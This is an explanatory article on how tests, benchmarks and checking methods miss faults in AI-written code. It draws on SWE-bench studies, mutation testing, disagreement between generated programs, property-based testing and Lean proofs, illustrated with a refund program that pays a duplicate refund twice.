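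A test with the right input can still miss a fault if its expected result is wrong. For example, a test that submits a duplicate refund passes if its expected result is two payments. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), language models wrote tests using inputs that trigger known faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour, but the tests detected at most about 30% of the faults.

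### Patches that passed the tests and were still wrong

Much of the evidence on weak tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks that professional programmers screened for quality. Each task comes from a Python project and includes an issue, a written report of a problem. A patch counts as correct if it passes tests from the pull request in which the developers fixed that problem. The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different patch can lack something important and still pass.

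*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. According to the issue, a curve-fitting function needed to handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The original test covered only the case where both had missing values. One agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. If x is 1, 2, 3 and y is 2, missing, 6, the patch keeps three values of x and two of y, and the function fails.

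*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author, strengthened the tests for many more tasks. In one Django task, the program had to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The developers' fix converted the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test used only the password "secret", which is already text.

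Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, first ran all of each project's tests, because the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. They then had a language model write new tests to expose differences between the agent's patch and the developers' patch.

| Work | Additional check | Result for patches that had passed |
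|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% failed |
| Wang and colleagues | New tests that look for differences from the developers' fix | 29.6% behaved differently |
| *UTBoost* | New tests for 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 of 584 were wrong (15.7%) |
| *SWE-ABS* | Stronger tests across the benchmark | 2,184 of 11,041 failed (19.8%) |

A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues read 77 differing patches and found 22 certainly wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

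The share of omissions depends on how researchers classify the errors. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues read 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but miss an unusual one. Of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues read, only 5.2% differed from the developers' fix because the agent had left out one of the developers' changes, and 27.3% because it had changed something extra. Some of the extra changes handled more situations than the developers' fix did, which could be an improvement.

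But the largest group in that sample, 46.8% of the patches, changed the same behaviour as the developers' fix in a different way. This group can include patches that handle fewer inputs than the developers' fix, so the 5.2% probably understates omissions. The 27.3% still shows that tests can miss unrequested additions as well as missing behaviour.

Stronger tests don't catch everything either. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 30 Django patches that had passed both the original tests and those from *SWE-ABS*, and found three that were wrong on an input no test used. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared model-written code with human code for 212 real commits, and found that a missing feature can go unnoticed because the project has no test for it. In some cases the model had made no change at all.

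Added tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found that new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the developers' own solution, and they corrected or removed those tests. Without these 53 tasks, there are still 1,683 rejected patches, or 15% of the original total. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that some of the original tests also required things the issue never mentioned.

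One safeguard is to reject a patch only when someone can produce an input on which it fails. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) turned such inputs into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. Even so, two of its authors independently checked 15 patches that this method had labelled wrong, and one agreed with the label on 10 and the other on 12.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

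Coding agents often write tests while they work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found little connection between writing tests and solving tasks on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of all tasks and wrote new test files for 2.4%, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote new test files for 97.6%.

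Since the models differ in other ways, the researchers also changed the instructions. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 of the 500 tasks, the same number as before, but it gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests, it solved 304 tasks instead of 317 and used 49% fewer input tokens. The differences in tasks solved by Kimi and two other models were not statistically significant, but the Kimi result is compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points.

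The content of the tests may partly explain the small effect. An assertion makes a test fail if a condition is false, while a print statement only displays a value. On solved tasks where it wrote tests, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 5 assertions and 20 print statements. Printed output can reveal a missing duplicate check only if the agent reads it and knows that Ben should appear once.

The experiment also couldn't measure some of the benefit, because success was defined by the benchmark's own tests. The Django patches passed those tests without the text conversion, so an agent whose own test had led it to add the conversion would have received the same score.

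In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 repair tasks, then ran those tests on 82,579 patches that the official tests had already classed as correct or wrong. The table shows four of the 12 agents. The last column gives the share of tasks where the agent's tests reproduced the problem and classified every patch correctly.

| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
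|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is a harsh standard, because each task averaged about 133 patches and the researchers had removed the easiest tasks. The middle columns matter more to a programmer. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected most of the wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones, so using them to screen patches automatically would block a lot of good work.

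In one task, the web server Caddy had to accept several network addresses in one setting. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the old program, as Guo and colleagues required of their tests, and passed on the developers' fix. But the test didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, and it required an error for an empty setting, which they don't. The issue mentioned neither point, so the agent had to guess. As a result, its test accepted a wrong patch and rejected a correct one.

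### Why code and tests from one model can share an omission

When a model writes tests after writing the code, it predicts the tests from text that includes the code. After writing `round(float(row["amount"]))`, it may therefore write a test that expects a payment of 12 for a refund of 12.40. That test passes, and it will fail if somebody later corrects the rounding.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models. They collected generated programs that ran but gave some wrong answers, excluding those that failed more than half of the reference tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the gap.

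*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports an even lower figure for individual tests. When models saw buggy code, only 2.98% of the tests they wrote failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Many of the others treated the bug as correct behaviour.

Writing the tests first removes the influence of the code, but a 25% detection rate is still low. If a model tends to overlook duplicate refunds, it can omit both the check and the test, even when it writes them separately. The AI-built database engine described earlier may be an example, since it passed all 282 of its AI-written tests while mishandling missing values.

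Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't reveal the problem. A test using a file with one good refund and one unreadable amount runs every line of `pay_refunds`, including the `pass`, so coverage is 100%. The missing duplicate check doesn't lower that figure because it has no lines to count. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found only a weak relationship between coverage and bug detection when models wrote tests from buggy code, though it could be moderate or strong when they started from correct code.

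### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes copies of a working program, plants one fault in each copy and runs the tests on all of them. Each faulty copy is a mutant. Suppose a programmer has added a duplicate check to the refund program, and the tool makes a mutant without it. If every test still passes, the programmer knows that none of them covers duplicates and can add one that does.

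In *SWE-ABS*, tests based on mutants, which are plausible but wrong patches written by a model, were more useful than tests based on coverage. Yu and colleagues' first set of new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised this to 198. Adding tests to reject the mutants that passed the existing tests raised it to 251.

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used mutants to grade tests written by six agents. The agents received detailed descriptions of 165 command-line programs and wrote a full set of tests for each without seeing the code. The researchers had prepared an average of 74 mutants per program, each breaking a single requirement. They also asked the agents to write the programs.

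| Model | Mutants detected | Tests that the correct program passes | Reference tests that the agent's own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The agents were much better at writing the programs than at writing tests that expose faults in them. Most of their tests were valid, so a programmer could easily mistake a large set of passing tests for a thorough one. The mutants were hard to detect, since 73% failed only one reference test, so the scores might be higher for more obvious faults.

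Two examples show how the tests fell short. The search tool ast-grep should accept several files, but one mutant ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's test passed because it supplied only one file. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Claude Opus 5's test requested the right script but missed the error because it checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands.

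Combining tests from different models helped only a little. Claude Opus 5's tests alone detected 54% of all the mutants, and adding those from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%. If the three models' tests had missed mutants independently, about 18% would have escaped all three sets, but 41% did. Tests from another company's model are therefore a less independent check than they seem.

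GPT-5.6 Sol's score on 30 of the programs fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when Egashira and colleagues replaced their detailed descriptions with the developers' own documentation. Giving Sol a working copy of each program in addition to the description barely changed its score, from 37.7% to 38.1%. A working copy shows the right answer for any input, but the tester still has to choose the inputs.

Mutation testing has a more basic limit when the program is incomplete. A tool can change the rounding or the success message in the original refund program, but it can't remove a check for duplicates that the program never had. The mutants in *TestSuiteBench* could represent omissions because the researchers started from complete programs.

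### Comparing several programs for the same task

A programmer who has no correct program to check against can ask a model for several versions and compare their outputs. If two versions give different answers to the same input and only one answer can be right, at least one version is wrong. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use such disagreements to derive a lower bound on the error rate.

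Let e be the probability that a randomly generated program gives a wrong answer to a randomly chosen input. Let D be the probability that two independently generated programs give different answers to such an input. Whenever they differ, the first is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are. The probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so

D ≤ e + e = 2e, and therefore e ≥ D/2

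Suppose every refund file contains a duplicate, and a model's programs differ only in whether they check for duplicates. If a share p of the programs lacks the check, two programs disagree when exactly one of them has it, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Programs without the check | Disagreement | Guaranteed minimum error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 24% | 40% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% | 90% |
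| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The bound always holds, but it becomes less useful as the omission becomes more common. If every program lacks the check, they all pay Ben twice, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. They generated 10 programs per exercise and ran them on 1,000 inputs. The programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP exercises where some output was wrong, and on 66% of such exercises in HumanEval. When all the programs agreed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP and about 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% overall.

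The extended version, also titled *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), gives results for each model. On HumanEval, disagreement between a model's programs revealed 92% of the exercises with errors for the small Llama 3.1 8B, but only 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude made fewer errors, but its programs rarely disagreed, so the errors it did make were harder to find. The method may also work less well for other models that give consistent answers.

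Generating more programs, and more varied ones, improved detection. For GPT-4o on MBPP, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the detection rate from 54% to 81%, and using 50 programs instead of 10 increased it from 72% to 81%.

The guarantee assumes that each input has one correct answer. Given "$20.00", one refund program may stop while another lists the row as a problem, and the request allows either. The disagreement doesn't prove that either program violates the request, but it shows the programmer a choice that the request leaves open.

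### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. The refund program could have these rules:

- The total paid equals the sum of the amounts, counting each refund ID once.
- Repeating a row doesn't change the payments.
- The number of payments plus the number of reported problems equals the number of different refund IDs.

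The rule about repeated rows doesn't require the programmer to know the correct payments. The tool runs the program on a file, runs it again with one row repeated, and compares the results. A program without the duplicate check breaks this rule whenever the repeated row contains a valid refund.

The choice of inputs still matters. Suppose a programmer writes only the rule about the total, and the tool picks refund IDs at random from a million possibilities. A file with ten rows then has about a 0.0045% chance of containing a duplicate. After 1,000 such files, the chance that at least one contained a duplicate is about 4.4%. The programmer has to tell the tool to repeat some IDs, and to do that must already have thought of duplicates.

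Generating more inputs has limited value. In the experiment by Valentin and colleagues, increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised GPT-4o's detection rate on MBPP only from 68% to 74%. The experiment compared programs with each other instead of checking them against rules, so it isn't a direct trial of property-based testing.

Agents also seem to test mostly for exact values. In the test files that Chen and colleagues examined, 51.5% to 59.7% of assertions required an exact value, depending on the model. Only 3.5% to 9.2% accepted a range, an approximate value or an expected error. Another 17% to 23% checked some other property, such as whether a collection contained a certain item, but checking a property on one chosen input isn't property-based testing.

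### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, not just the thousands that a property-based test can try. The programmer writes a formal specification, which is a precise logical statement of what the program must do. A person or model then writes a proof that the program satisfies it, and software such as Lean checks every step. It is reasonable to accept a proof from a language model because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

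The following made-up Lean program is a simplified version of the refund program. It turns a list of refunds into a list of payments, with amounts in cents.

```lean
structure Refund where
  id : String
  customer : String
  cents : Nat

def payAll (refunds : List Refund) : List Refund :=
  refunds

theorem every_refund_paid (refunds : List Refund) :
    ∀ r ∈ refunds, r ∈ payAll refunds := by
  intro r h
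  exact h
```

The theorem states that every refund in the file appears among the payments, and the last two lines prove it for any file. The proof is valid even though the program pays Ben twice when R2 appears twice, because the theorem doesn't limit the number of payments. It would also allow an extra payment to Ana that nobody requested.

To rule out the double payment, the programmer could add a second theorem stating that no refund ID appears twice among the payments. That theorem is false for this program, since a file that lists R2 twice is a counterexample. Trying and failing to prove it would expose the missing check, but only after somebody had included the requirement.

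A success rate for machine-checked programs therefore shows how often a model can satisfy a given specification, not whether the specification is complete. A complete specification may be difficult to write for existing projects. Egashira and colleagues found the documentation of several too incomplete even for writing tests.

A proof also covers only what the specification describes. The Lean program starts with amounts that are already whole numbers of cents, so the proof does not cover reading "$20.00" from a file or a payment service that fails halfway through.

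### The refund program in six steps

These methods can work together. For the refund program, a programmer could start with a written list of requirements:

1. Pay the exact amount in the file.
2. Pay each refund ID once.
3. If an amount is unreadable, pay nothing for that row and report it.
4. Report success only if every payment succeeded.

The request didn't settle the third point, so the programmer has to ask or decide. There is some evidence that this step improves tests. With *REAgent* (2026), a system in which agents work from explicit requirements, 23% to 46% of tests were correct on average, compared with 13% for a model that wrote tests directly.

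The next step is to write tests that fail on the original program. A stand-in replaces the payment package, so no money moves.

| Test file | Expected result | Original program |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of 12.40 | One payment of 12.40 | Pays 12 |
| R2 listed twice at 8.75 | One payment of 8.75 | Pays 9 twice |
| One amount of "$20.00" | No payment, and a reported problem | Pays nothing and reports "All refunds paid" |

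The stand-in lets the tests run even though the real package doesn't exist, so they don't reveal the problem. The third step, static analysis, catches it with a registry lookup. A scanner with a rule against discarded exceptions, like the one Parris used, would also flag the catch-all handler.

In the fourth step, a tool uses generated files, including some with repeated IDs and unreadable amounts, to check the three general rules from the section on property-based testing. The fifth step is fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose. The programmer makes the stand-in refuse a payment and checks that the program reports it. After correcting the program, the programmer also temporarily removes the new duplicate check to confirm that a test fails.

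Finally, somebody who understands refunds reviews the requirements, not the code. That person might ask what happens if an employee runs the program again the next day with the same file. The corrected program removes duplicates within a file but keeps no record of earlier runs, so it would pay every customer a second time. The requirement "pay each refund ID once" could apply to one file or to all files, and the tests and rules covered only one run.

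The table shows what each step would find if the requirements were the four listed above.

| Fault | Tests that fail first | Static analysis | Properties | Fault injection | Review of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake payment package | Missed with a stand-in | Caught | Missed with a stand-in | Missed with a stand-in | Missed |
| Unrequested rounding | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
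| Discarded errors | Caught | Caught with a suitable rule | Caught if some amounts are unreadable | Caught | Missed |
| No duplicate check | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Second payment on another day | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if the reviewer thinks of it |

Some of these steps have support from experiments, while others are still mainly advice.

| Step | Evidence from trials | Still advice |
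|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Better tests, and fewer successful attacks in the small BaxBench runs described earlier | Listing business rules such as "once" |
| Tests before code | 25% of faults detected, compared with 14% | Having a person write the expected answers |
| Static analysis | Finds many invented names, with some false alarms | Using it to find missing business rules |
| Properties | Only indirect evidence from generated inputs | Using general rules to find omissions |
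| Fault injection | Mutants led to stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* | Making outside services fail |
| Review of requirements | No direct trial | The whole step |

None of these trials tested all six steps together. Their detection rates can't be combined as if the steps were independent, because the tests, properties and planted faults all depend on the same list of requirements.
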